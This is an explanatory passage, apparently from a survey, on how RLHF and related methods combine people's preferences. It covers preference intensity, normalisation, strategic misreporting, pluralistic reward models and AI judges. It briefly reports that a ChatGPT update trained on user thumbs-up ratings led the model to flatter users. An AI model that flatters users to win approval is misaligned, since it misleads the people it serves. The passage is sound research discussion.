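For a single pair, the best gap between the two answers' scores is the average amount people would pay to get the answer they prefer, with payments for the second answer counted as negative. If the 80% of students with higher incomes would each pay $1 to leave the grant out, and the 20% with lower incomes would each pay $9 to include it, the average is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = $1 in favour of including it. A version for DPO replaces the scores with the scaled log-ratios.

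The researchers collected over 25,000 of these judgements on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena. Labellers informally reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. Some judgements used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of money. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just an error message. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal.

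The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues as evidence that this makes little difference. In that review, the median hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, but some studies found much larger overstatement. The reward model would learn the same relative gaps between answers if everyone overstated by the same proportion, but not if people overstated more for answers they felt they ought to value, such as safety warnings.

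Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, provided the training data, and only one of them judged each pair. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set that several of them judged. Five people are enough to show that the question can be answered, but too few to show how preference intensity varies across a population.

On held-out pairs, DPO trained on payments predicted the payments with 55.92% less squared error than DPO trained on choices alone. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that payments contain information that choices lack, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because only one of the two models was trained on payments. When payments are noisy, a model that minimises squared error also learns to predict small gaps between answers, which lowers the error even if the model can't distinguish important improvements from trivial ones.

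They also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution across pairs had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the logistic curve in that model describes noise in the choice between two given answers. The model doesn't predict how many pairs in a dataset have large gaps.

A better test asked labellers to choose between two whole models, which was practical because the models differed on only three prompts. Training on a labeller's payments picked the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on their choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments was right 91.7% of the time and training on choices 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeller is indifferent. The results support the claim that knowing the intensity of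 preferences helps to settle trade-offs between prompts. However, the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With simulated labels that gave the exact gap in reward, training on gaps produced a 50% higher average reward than training on choices, and it did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. With the real payments, the gains were much smaller:

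| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks held-out pairs as the labeller did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

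The model trained on payments was less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate on substance, the trade-off Whitfill and Slocum wanted. But both models ranked pairs only slightly better than chance overall, and both lost to GPT-4 in more than 94% of comparisons. The results depended heavily on the optimisation strength. At λ = 100, training on payments raised overall accuracy from 50% to 65%, while at λ = 4 both methods scored 34%.

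### Do finer labels tell a developer more?

Kagrecha and colleagues point out that a finer scale can distinguish two policies with the same 60% approval. For example, opinions might cluster at the two ends of the scale for an abortion policy and near the middle for a traffic policy.

To see how best to combine such ratings, they had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They then tested two ways of using the answers of up to 20 people to predict the spread of answers among the other 19. One method averaged the answers and pulled the result towards a typical distribution. The other was a small neural network that learned how each person's answers related to everyone else's.

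When the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, the network needed about 17 people to match the simple average of 18 people's ratings. It needed about 10 on a five-point scale, or 44% fewer, and 54% fewer on the full scale. This is probably because a network can learn who rates harshly. If someone who usually gives low scores gives a slightly positive one, other people's scores are probably high. A yes-or-no answer loses most of this information, and so does simple averaging, which estimates the share of people above each point on the scale by counting who is above it.

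With the coarser losses that reward models usually train on, the saving on a five-point scale fell to 29%. In the researchers' illustration, it fell to 20% after they counted the extra labels needed to train the network. They argue that language model developers could save money in the same way, but they didn't train a reward model or a language model to check. The method also depends on linking each person's answers across questions, which anonymous preference data doesn't allow.

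*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), by contrast, suggests that asking how strongly people prefer an answer may add little. The survey includes an analysis of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators compared each pair of answers, graded the strength of their preference and explained it in writing. When a simple classifier used one annotator's feedback to predict the majority's choice, most of the useful information came from which answer the annotator preferred, and the grade and written comments added only a little.

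That result follows partly from the choice of target. An annotator's vote helps determine the majority, so the two would often match even without any shared opinion. If three annotators tossed coins, each would be on the majority side 75% of the time. More importantly, the majority's choice is a binary label. For the Pell Grant pair, the target would be "leave it out", and a strong preference for including the grant would count as useful only if it helped predict that result. The analysis therefore doesn't test whether grades help find the answer with the highest average utility, or how badly the losing side fares.

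The same analysis provides some evidence that grades aren't just noise. When the classifier was told which answer an annotator preferred, the written comments added about 0.89 bits of information about how strong the preference was. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. When the researchers shuffled the comments between annotators, this fell to zero. Some of the link between comments and grades may be trivial, though, since an annotator who ticks "slightly better" may well write "slightly better" in the comment.

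### Whose strong preference is stronger?

Averaging people's ratings of how strongly they prefer an answer makes sense only if a point on the scale means the same to everyone. The HelpSteer3 survey warns that annotators use rating scales inconsistently, for example by staying near the middle, and that the order of the answers can affect their scores.

A common remedy is to normalise each person's numbers. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing every payment by the standard deviation of that labeller's payments, so that everybody's numbers have the same spread. This works well if two people have the same preferences but one writes numbers ten times as large.

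It can go wrong if people really do care to different degrees. Suppose the students each judge ten pairs and report their utility gaps truthfully, with a plus or minus sign for the answer they prefer. A lower-income student reports +0.9 for including the grant and −0.1 on each of the other nine pairs. A higher-income student reports −0.1 for including the grant, −0.1 on four other pairs and +0.1 on the remaining five. Their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1:

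| Support for including the grant | Lower-income students (20%) | Higher-income students (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| After normalising | +3.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Normalising reverses the result because it gives everyone's answers the same spread, which counts each unit of a lower-income student's utility a third as much as a unit of a higher-income student's. Ge and colleagues made a similar assumption when they gave every person's list of weights the same overall magnitude.

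Whitfill and Slocum justify the division by proving that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant doesn't change which models that person prefers. The proof is correct for one person, and they aim to satisfy one developer. But when a developer pools several people's preferences, the constants determine how much each person counts. They also point out that the pooled payments form a single smooth peak after normalising, and take this as a sign that there is no serious problem. But the division gives everyone's payments the same spread whether or not they care equally, so the shape of the curve can't show that the weights are right.

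Using money as a common unit also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. If a dollar matters three times as much to the lower-income students, they will offer only $3 for information that they would otherwise value at $9. The average payment then becomes 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20, and training leaves the grant out. Poorer people lose influence even though everyone has answered honestly.

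Economists have argued for decades about whether anyone can make such comparisons. Lionel Robbins held in the 1930s that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so any such claim must rest on a value judgement. John Harsanyi replied that people make these comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in others' place, and that this is reasonable because human minds are broadly alike. He also proved in 1955 that if a society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, its preferences must amount to a weighted sum of individual utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this theorem to justify maximising such a sum. However, the theorem doesn't supply the weights, which normalising and money each set by assumption.

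Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when people have cardinal utilities that can't be compared between them. So even a perfect measure of how strongly each person prefers an answer wouldn't be enough by itself. Sen also argued that rough comparisons between people are often enough. Including the grant has the higher total utility as long as a unit of a lower-income student's utility counts for more than 4/9 of a higher-income student's, since 0.2 × 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.8 × 0.1. A developer who is confident that the right ratio is between one half and two can therefore include the grant without knowing the exact ratio. Normalising and the $3 payments both gave the opposite result because they used a ratio of one third, which is below 4/9.

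### Will people report honestly?

People can gain by misreporting even when they give only rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this weakness from the Borda rule. In the loan example with five annotators, B wins by seven points to A's six. Suppose two of the three who rank the answers A, B, C pretend to prefer C to B. B falls to five points, C rises to four, and A wins with six. The two annotators get the answer they wanted by falsely claiming to prefer lending everything to lending a limited sum.

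Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer makes misreporting easier because they can exaggerate. If the higher-income students claim that leaving the grant out is worth $3 to them instead of $1, the average payment becomes 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 3 = −$0.60. A scale with fixed ends limits how much people can exaggerate, but if everyone chooses an endpoint, the result is an 80–20 headcount again.

Normalising stops people from gaining influence by inflating all their numbers equally, but they can still concentrate their influence. If a higher-income student reports −0.1 on the grant and zero on everything else, her normalised opposition to the grant rises from 1 to 3.3. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying payments from a fixed budget, which would at least make her give up influence on the other pairs. Making people pay real money would also discourage exaggeration, but it would favour those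 who have more of it.

No choice of rule entirely removes the incentive to misreport preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. Gibbard's version also covers ballots that record how strongly people prefer each option. With these ballots too, the best report for some people will depend on what others report. The theorem applies to rules that must work for all possible preferences, and it shows that opportunities to manipulate exist but not how common they are.

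Paid annotators may not bother to manipulate the results, since they rarely have a stake in the model's answers and don't know how others are voting. The risk seems greater when developers train on feedback from users, who might include a company that wants the model to recommend its products.

One way to make exaggeration useless is to take a median. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, that estimates each labeller's preferences separately and combines the estimates by a kind of median. This makes the method approximately strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain much by misreporting. If the median report on the grant is $1 for leaving it out, a student on that side gains nothing by raising her report to $100. But the median also removes the effect of strong preferences that are genuine, so the lower-income students' $9 has no more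 effect than $1 would.

Wojtowicz and colleagues face the same trade-off in their own August 2026 work. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that people report their weights to the developer. To prevent exaggeration, they use the reports only to determine which of two answers each person prefers, then settle each pair separately by a vote. They allow any voting rule under which extra support for an answer never makes it less likely to be chosen. They prove that every such procedure is strategyproof and that, when everyone has the same preferences, it produces the result they like best.

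One of these procedures is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. In 1977, Gibbard showed that it is essentially the only strategyproof method that respects unanimity when people can have any preferences over lotteries between options. The assumption about features narrows the possible preferences enough to allow other such methods. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that one model with fixed parameters can reproduce the average effect of a random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Developers therefore don't need to train a separate model for each person.

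In the same idealised setting, ordinary RLHF is also strategyproof if annotators make no mistakes and the training questions match the ones the model will face. The loan example differs because strong optimisation there selects one winner from three answers, so lowering B's score can help A. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, the model chooses between two given answers at a time, and its choices reproduce the votes on average instead of always following the top score.

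Honest reports can still lead to a poor outcome. For the Pell Grant question, a random dictatorship would leave the information out 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.44, compared with 0.47 for tossing a coin and 0.52 for always including the information. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit when a few people very strongly prefer one answer and most people slightly prefer the other.

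They found no such extreme cases in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and preferences between language model answers, where random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable benefit. However, they used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much people cared from the choices people made between pairs of options. If a few people cared far more than their choices revealed, the test would have missed them.

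## Can a model learn several sets of preferences instead of one?

The Pell Grant question is hard only because every student gets the same answer. If the chatbot mentioned the grant to lower-income students and left it out for everyone else, average utility would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.60, compared with 0.52 for always including it and 0.42 for always leaving it out. To do this, training has to keep more than one score per answer. Researchers have proposed several ways:

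| What training keeps | What the labels must include |
|---|---|
| A range of scores for each answer | Ordinary comparisons |
| One reward model per group | Several comparisons linked to each annotator |
| A set of reward models that together match the votes | The share of votes on each pair |
| A reward that depends on the user | Several comparisons linked to each user |
| A separate mix of answers for each group | One comparison per person, plus group memberships |

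### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning alongside their Borda theorem. Their reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over scores. One version learns a mean and a spread, and another learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. The predicted win rate of answer A over answer B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

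Ordinary comparisons contain some evidence about how much people's opinions of an answer vary. Suppose a good answer beats a poor one 98% of the time. A third answer divides people, so it beats the poor one only 70% of the time and loses to the good one 70% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 91% for the first comparison and 77% for the other two. A model that gives each answer a bell curve of scores can match all three rates if the divisive answer's curve has a standard deviation of about 2.6 and the others have 1.

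The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer in one part of the dataset, and the answer that didn't go along with a harmful request in the other. A reward model trained on both parts isn't given the instruction that applied to each comparison. A detailed reply to a dangerous request does well under the first instruction and badly under the second, so its scores should be widely spread. For the dataset as a whole, the researchers measure how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers and how much from the spread of each answer's scores. They report that the method detected the mixed instructions, and that marking down answers with widely spread scores makes a reward model less likely to favour unsafe answers.

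Two conflicting sets of instructions are probably easier to detect than differences in values. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar model on ordinary disagreements between annotators, it identified the pairs that divided them only somewhat better than chance. The method also can't detect two equally sized groups with exactly opposite preferences, because their votes tie, and any spread fits a tie as long as the means are equal.

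A wide spread also doesn't show who likes an answer. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that the method can express uncertainty about a reward but can't predict the reward for a particular user. For example, a chatbot could learn that opinions differ about the Pell Grant without being able to identify which students to tell about it.

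### One reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin *MaxMin-RLHF* with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. Suppose 20% of annotators choose an answer 90% of the time and the other 80% choose it 20% of the time. The pooled win rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%, which is 56 percentage points below the smaller group's rate. That gap is the 70-point difference between the groups multiplied by the larger group's share, 0.8. The theorem extends this to the trained policy. The smaller a group is, and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's, the more it loses compared with a policy trained for it alone.

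The result is a weaker argument against single rewards than its name suggests. If two groups have different ideal policies, any one policy must fall short for at least one of them, however many reward models it was trained with. This limit also applies to MaxMin-RLHF, which still produces one policy but changes how the shortfall is divided between the groups.

One method starts by sorting annotators into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and gives each one a reward model. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, refits each model to its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It then trains a policy to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. Each training step finds the group with the lowest reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that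 group's reward.

If this rule were applied to the students' true utilities without a KL penalty, the model would include the grant 40% of the time. Both groups would then have a utility of 0.46. Including the grant more often would reduce the utility of the higher-income students, and including it less often would reduce that of the lower-income students. The average utility would also be 0.46, which is less than the 0.52 from always including the grant.

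The result depends on where each group's utility scale starts, which comparisons don't show. If we add 0.4 to both of the lower-income students' utilities, the rule leaves the grant out every time.

In a small experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. A GPT-2 model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The test shows that a single reward can neglect a minority's preference even when it is compatible with the majority's.

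A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. GPT-4 played the annotators. When both groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller one, worse than tossing a coin. The clustering algorithm sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Averaged over the three pairs of groups, the win rates were:

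| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, ten times as many users from A | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The clustering used equal numbers from both groups, so the middle row is the closest comparison. Most of group B's improvement over the top row comes from balancing the data. The remaining gap of about four points is uncertain because each test used only 50 prompts.

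### Reward models that together match the votes

Annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree, and the same person can have different priorities in different contexts. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) therefore avoids sorting people into groups. It trains a set of reward models, called an ensemble, and gives each model a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the models that score A above B have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people would choose A, models with 70% of the weight should prefer it.

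Each reward model in an ensemble ranks answers consistently, but the ensemble can still reproduce a Condorcet cycle. In the earlier loan example, an ensemble with one reward model for each of the four groups, weighted by group size, matches all three win rates exactly.

A fairly small ensemble can come close to matching a large population. If a developer picked k people at random and had a reward model that matched each person's preferences, the average squared error in the predicted win rates would be at most 1/(4k). The typical error is no more than 10 percentage points with 25 members, and no more than 5 with 100. Halpern and colleagues prove that ensembles of about this size exist. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated one in a reasonable time, even for one prompt with known win rates. In practice, Halpern and colleagues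 build the ensemble step by step, training each new member to correct the remaining errors.

They report that these ensembles predict the votes better than the best possible single reward. However, they treat a single reward as predicting that everyone chooses the higher-scoring answer. When people split 70:30 on a pair, that prediction is at least 30 points off, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can predict 70%. The comparison shows that one ranking can't represent a divided population, but not that the ensemble predicts win rates better than an ordinary reward model.

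Win rates also don't determine which ensemble is right. The loan win rates would be the same if 35% of people ranked the answers A, B, C, 35% ranked them B, C, A, 25% ranked them C, A, B and 5% ranked them C, B, A. B would then be the first choice of 35% of people rather than the original 40%. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations can produce the same votes, and they aim only to find one that fits. The ensemble's members are possible points of view, and none has to belong to an actual group.

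A calibrated ensemble could contain members with extreme views, so the researchers also show how to remove them. They measure how often each member disagrees with a randomly chosen person and compare this with the lowest rate that any reward function could achieve. This comparison doesn't distinguish unacceptable views from unusual needs. In the student example, if the grant were the only question, a member that favours leaving it out would disagree with 20% of people, and a member that favours including it would disagree with 80%, four times as many. A developer who removed every member above three times the lowest rate would delete the only one that represents the lower-income students.

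### A reward fitted to the user

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, gives the reward model an extra input that describes the user. A second network, the encoder, converts a few of one person's comparisons into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers. The reward model uses these numbers, together with the answer, to predict the person's other choices. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions accurate, while a penalty keeps each user's distribution from moving too far from a common starting distribution. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not anyone's income or age.

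Suppose 20% of students are lower-income. They choose the cheaper of two colleges 80% of the time, while higher-income students do so 30% of the time. A new user who chooses the cheaper college three times in a row has an 83% chance of being lower-income. The encoder makes this kind of inference without naming the groups. Because it also estimates its own uncertainty, the system can select the questions that would reveal the most about the user.

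Comparisons don't determine the scale of anyone's rewards, so the learned rewards can be much larger for some users than for others. This makes it harder to train a policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore put the rewards on a bounded scale. Rescaling does less harm here than when developers pool people's preferences, because each user gets their own answer.

Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models outperformed existing methods by 10–25% across several datasets with conflicting preferences. In the language experiments, they measured how well the reward models predicted preferences. They used only simulated robotics tasks to test whether better rewards lead to better behaviour, so the gain in a chatbot's answers could be larger or smaller than 10–25%.

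### Groups that overlap

Developers sometimes know which groups their users belong to, for example from account settings. If the groups don't overlap, they can run NLHF separately for each one. But groups can overlap, as when a student is lower-income, a parent and in their first year. Ten such yes-or-no groups produce up to 1,024 combinations, and most would have too few people to learn from.

Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids splitting the data this way. For each group, it keeps a lottery over the possible answers and a weight. When a person arrives, it blends the lotteries of all their groups, and the person compares two answers. It then shifts those lotteries towards the preferred answer and gives more weight to the ones that would have done better than the blend. The final policy averages the blends from all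 the rounds.

With enough data, no single lottery is noticeably preferred to this policy, on average, within any of the named groups. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, each group also gets the bound on distortion that NLHF guarantees only for the population as a whole. Adding more groups requires little extra data, but small groups need a lot. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about a hundred times as many total comparisons as for the whole population.

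Group membership also has to be related to what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the usual worst case. For example, grouping students by birth month would not help with the Pell Grant problem.

To test GLHF, the researchers used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. For training, they turned each person's ratings into one simulated choice. They then used other people's ratings to measure how well the policy served those people. The six overlapping groups were all respondents and groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. Under the KL limit, no method could serve any one coffee more than about 73% of the time.

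| Method | Mean distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| A coffee at random | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

The worst-served group did better with a randomly chosen coffee than with NLHF. NLHF raised average welfare by serving the popular coffees more often, but this left several groups worse off. GLHF also raised average welfare above that of the random choice, though by much less. In a second study, a language model playing different people rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for NLHF.

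The simulated choices in these results contained no mistakes. With some noise added (β = 4), GLHF kept its lead in both studies. The researchers had already seen the coffee data when they chose the groups, so the groups may suit the method unusually well. Each study used a short, fixed list of options for a single question, and neither involved training a language model.

### Whose labels should a developer buy?

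Learning several sets of preferences takes more labels than learning one. One way to need fewer human labels is to have an AI system predict most of the labels from descriptions of people and to ask humans for the rest. The predictions will be more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a fixed budget of human labels when accuracy varies in this way.

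Their method, from October 2026, scores each person by how accurately the training data represents their preferences. It estimates how wrong each AI label is likely to be by checking it against the predictions of three other models. The value of replacing that label with a human one is then roughly

estimated error × the person's weight × (the person's current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer sets the weights and ρ. At ρ = 1, a person's current score doesn't affect how much correcting an error for them counts. At ρ = −5, correcting an error for someone with a score of 0.80 counts 1.56 times as much as correcting the same error for someone with a score of 0.90. The method buys the most valuable label, updates that person's score and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this method buys the best possible set of labels if the estimates are right.

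The tests used synthetic people with synthetic preferences, and the method received a person's true label whenever it queried them. At ρ = 1, giving double weight to a designated tenth of the people raised that group's average score by 9 to 10 percentage points, but it used more than a third of the budget and lowered the scores of the people the data represented worst. Setting ρ = −5 reduced both effects.

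The researchers then used DPO to train models on the mixed labels. With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, their method achieved 75–86% of the improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought, compared with 50–59% for the best alternative. This advantage was at most about half a percentage point in the average score. The developer's priorities mattered even less after training. In two of the datasets, changing them moved each measured outcome by no more than 0.13 points for people whose labels were in the training data. Choosing informative labels helped these models more than choosing whom to favour. The method is also designed to predict everyone's preferences accurately, which doesn't ensure that the people who most need an answer will get it.

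### What should the user see?

A developer with several reward models can train a policy for each, but still has to decide how the system should answer a question. Halpern and colleagues describe three options. The system can show a range of views (Overton pluralism), pick an answer at random so that each view appears in proportion to how many people hold it (distributional pluralism), or follow the perspective of a particular user or group (steerable pluralism). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) treats these as different goals that need different evidence.

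The choice matters a great deal to the students:

| What the chatbot does | Higher-income students | Lower-income students | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the grant out | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Samples in proportion to the groups | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Always includes the grant | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Matches every student correctly | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Sampling does badly here because a lower-income student sees the information only one time in five. It makes more sense for stories or images, where Halpern and colleagues recommend it to stop a model from repeating the same few high-scoring answers. An unusual poem harms nobody, and users who dislike it can ask for another.

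Showing several views protects people whom the system can't identify. If a chatbot covers both the grant and other ways to pay for college, higher-income students have to read a little more, but the others get the information they need. But a model can generate varied answers without including the views that people actually hold. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani surveyed, 29 set a clear pluralistic goal and checked it against a defined human population. Only four of these tested whether a model covers the range of people's views, and all four used a whole population as the standard, rather than the views within a particular country or subgroup.

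Matching gives the highest utility if it works, and Gârbacea argues that it can help users with minority preferences without making the majority worse off. A system can store a description of each user, keep a small set of extra parameters for each one, or put their past conversations in the prompt. She cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks.

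The chatbot will sometimes match a student to the wrong group. If it did this equally often for both groups, matching would still be better than always including the grant as long as fewer than 31% of matches were wrong. But wrongly leaving the grant out harms a student nine times as much as wrongly including it. The chatbot should therefore mention the grant to anyone with more than a 10% chance of being in the lower-income group, which includes every new user it has no information about. A model that has learned only which answer each group prefers can't be used to calculate this threshold, because the threshold depends on how strong those preferences are.

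### Who belongs to which group?

Methods that use named groups depend on which groups the developer names. In the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, people's choices varied widely within countries but little between them, so a model that adapts to a user's country would miss most of the variation. Inferring groups from people's choices avoids stereotypes based on demographic labels, but the developer has to know which comparisons came from the same person and, for MaxMin-RLHF, guess the number of groups. Calibrated ensembles need neither group names nor a record of who made each comparison, but the developer can't tell from the votes which member of the ensemble suits a given user.

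A model can predict the overall vote correctly and still be wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these two figures still correctly predicts that 50% of people prefer A overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Developers who adapt answers to groups therefore have to test their models on each group separately.

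Finer groups make those tests less reliable. Dividing a survey of 1,000 people evenly by six age bands, two genders and five religions leaves about 17 people in each of the 60 combinations. The margin of error for an even split is then about 24 percentage points, compared with 3 for the whole sample. A model trained on such groups can learn differences that are only sampling error. GLHF and variational preference learning reduce the problem by sharing data between groups or users, but they can't supply missing information about a small group whose preferences are unlike anyone else's.

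### Does matching narrow what people hear?

A model that learns what a user likes may keep giving them views they already hold. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, psychological manipulation, and the locking in of a person's present values among the dangers of personalisation. She thinks developers can manage these dangers by letting models adapt only within limits that apply to everybody. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly so that no user gets a model built around their views alone. But if the system always matches a user to the same one of four policies, that user will still hear only one perspective, although other users will hear it too.

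This could hurt users even on nonpolitical topics. A model fitted to the choices of a lower-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might learn to leave it out, and she would never learn why it might matter to her. None of the experiments with these methods followed real users over time, so they can't show how often matching has this effect or whether Gârbacea's limits would prevent it.

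### When one answer has to serve everyone

Some decisions can't vary from user to user. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three pluralistic goals with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model can explain the options to each resident in terms of that resident's priorities, but the city still has to open a given street to cars or close it. A chatbot's developer faces similar decisions. If a user asks for help with something that could injure other people, those people's preferences matter too, and an answer matched only to the user would ignore them. Gârbacea's safety limits also apply to everyone, and people disagree about where they should be.

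Separate reward models still help with such decisions because they show who would lose from each option. But to choose an option, the developer has to pick a rule for combining the rewards.

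## Do written principles, AI judges or public deliberation avoid the problem?

Developers can also write down how a model should behave instead of using a formula to combine rewards. A written principle can protect a minority outright. If a chatbot's rules say "mention financial aid to any student who might qualify", the 80–20 vote against the Pell Grant no longer matters. Anyone can read and criticise such a rule, which is hard to do with a hundred thousand comparisons. But somebody has to choose the rule, and a person or another model has to judge which answers follow it.

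### What do developers use now?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they train their models. Developers describe using a mixture of training signals. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that after instruction tuning, it trains its models by reinforcement learning on a combination of rewards from several sources. A ChatGPT update that flattered users had added a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

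Other developers still use comparisons in training but have models, rather than human annotators, make many of them. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its earlier model V3. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference. Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model compare its own answers in pairs, using written criteria. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

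None of these accounts shows how much weight each signal has in a current model. For the leading closed models, outsiders don't know how many human comparisons go into training, who makes them, what instructions those people follow or what happens when they disagree. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the Borda result, for example, describes today's assistants.

### How does an AI judge apply a principle?

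Anthropic researchers introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, repeatedly revises its answer to fit principles drawn from a list, and is then trained to imitate the final versions. In the second stage, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a judge model receives a prompt, some principles and two answers to compare, labelled A and B. The developer records the probability that the judge outputs each letter and uses these probabilities to train an ordinary reward model.

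Suppose the prompt is the loan question and the principle is "Choose the answer that better protects the user from financial harm." The judge gives A, the refusal, a 90% probability. The reward model trains on this pair as if nine in ten annotators had picked A. The 90% measures the judge's confidence that A fits the principle better, so the label leaves out how strongly people prefer one answer to the other, just as a human vote does.

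Now suppose the constitution has four principles. Three favour refusing and the fourth, about family ties, favours lending, each with 90% confidence. An older Anthropic text, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, quote, describes the model drawing one principle each time it judges a pair. If every principle is equally likely, A's average label is

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

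and the fitted gap is 0.847, exactly as it was when 70% of annotators preferred A. The principles have taken the place of voters. The Borda result of Siththaranjan and colleagues covers this case too, because the principle behind each label is hidden context that the reward model doesn't see. Repetition also matters. If the constitution's authors added two paraphrases of the family principle, each side would have three principles and the average label would fall to 50%.

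A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer and assigns points to each, so a judge can score one answer at a time instead of comparing answers. A developer could award nine points for telling students about aid they may qualify for and one point for leaving out what they don't need, and the chatbot would learn to include the grant. Unlike a vote, the rubric records that one consideration matters nine times as much as another. But whoever writes the rubric chooses that ratio, and so compares the students' interests on their behalf. And if the judge uses the rubric only to pick the better of two answers, training again ignores how much better it is.

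### Who settles conflicts between principles?

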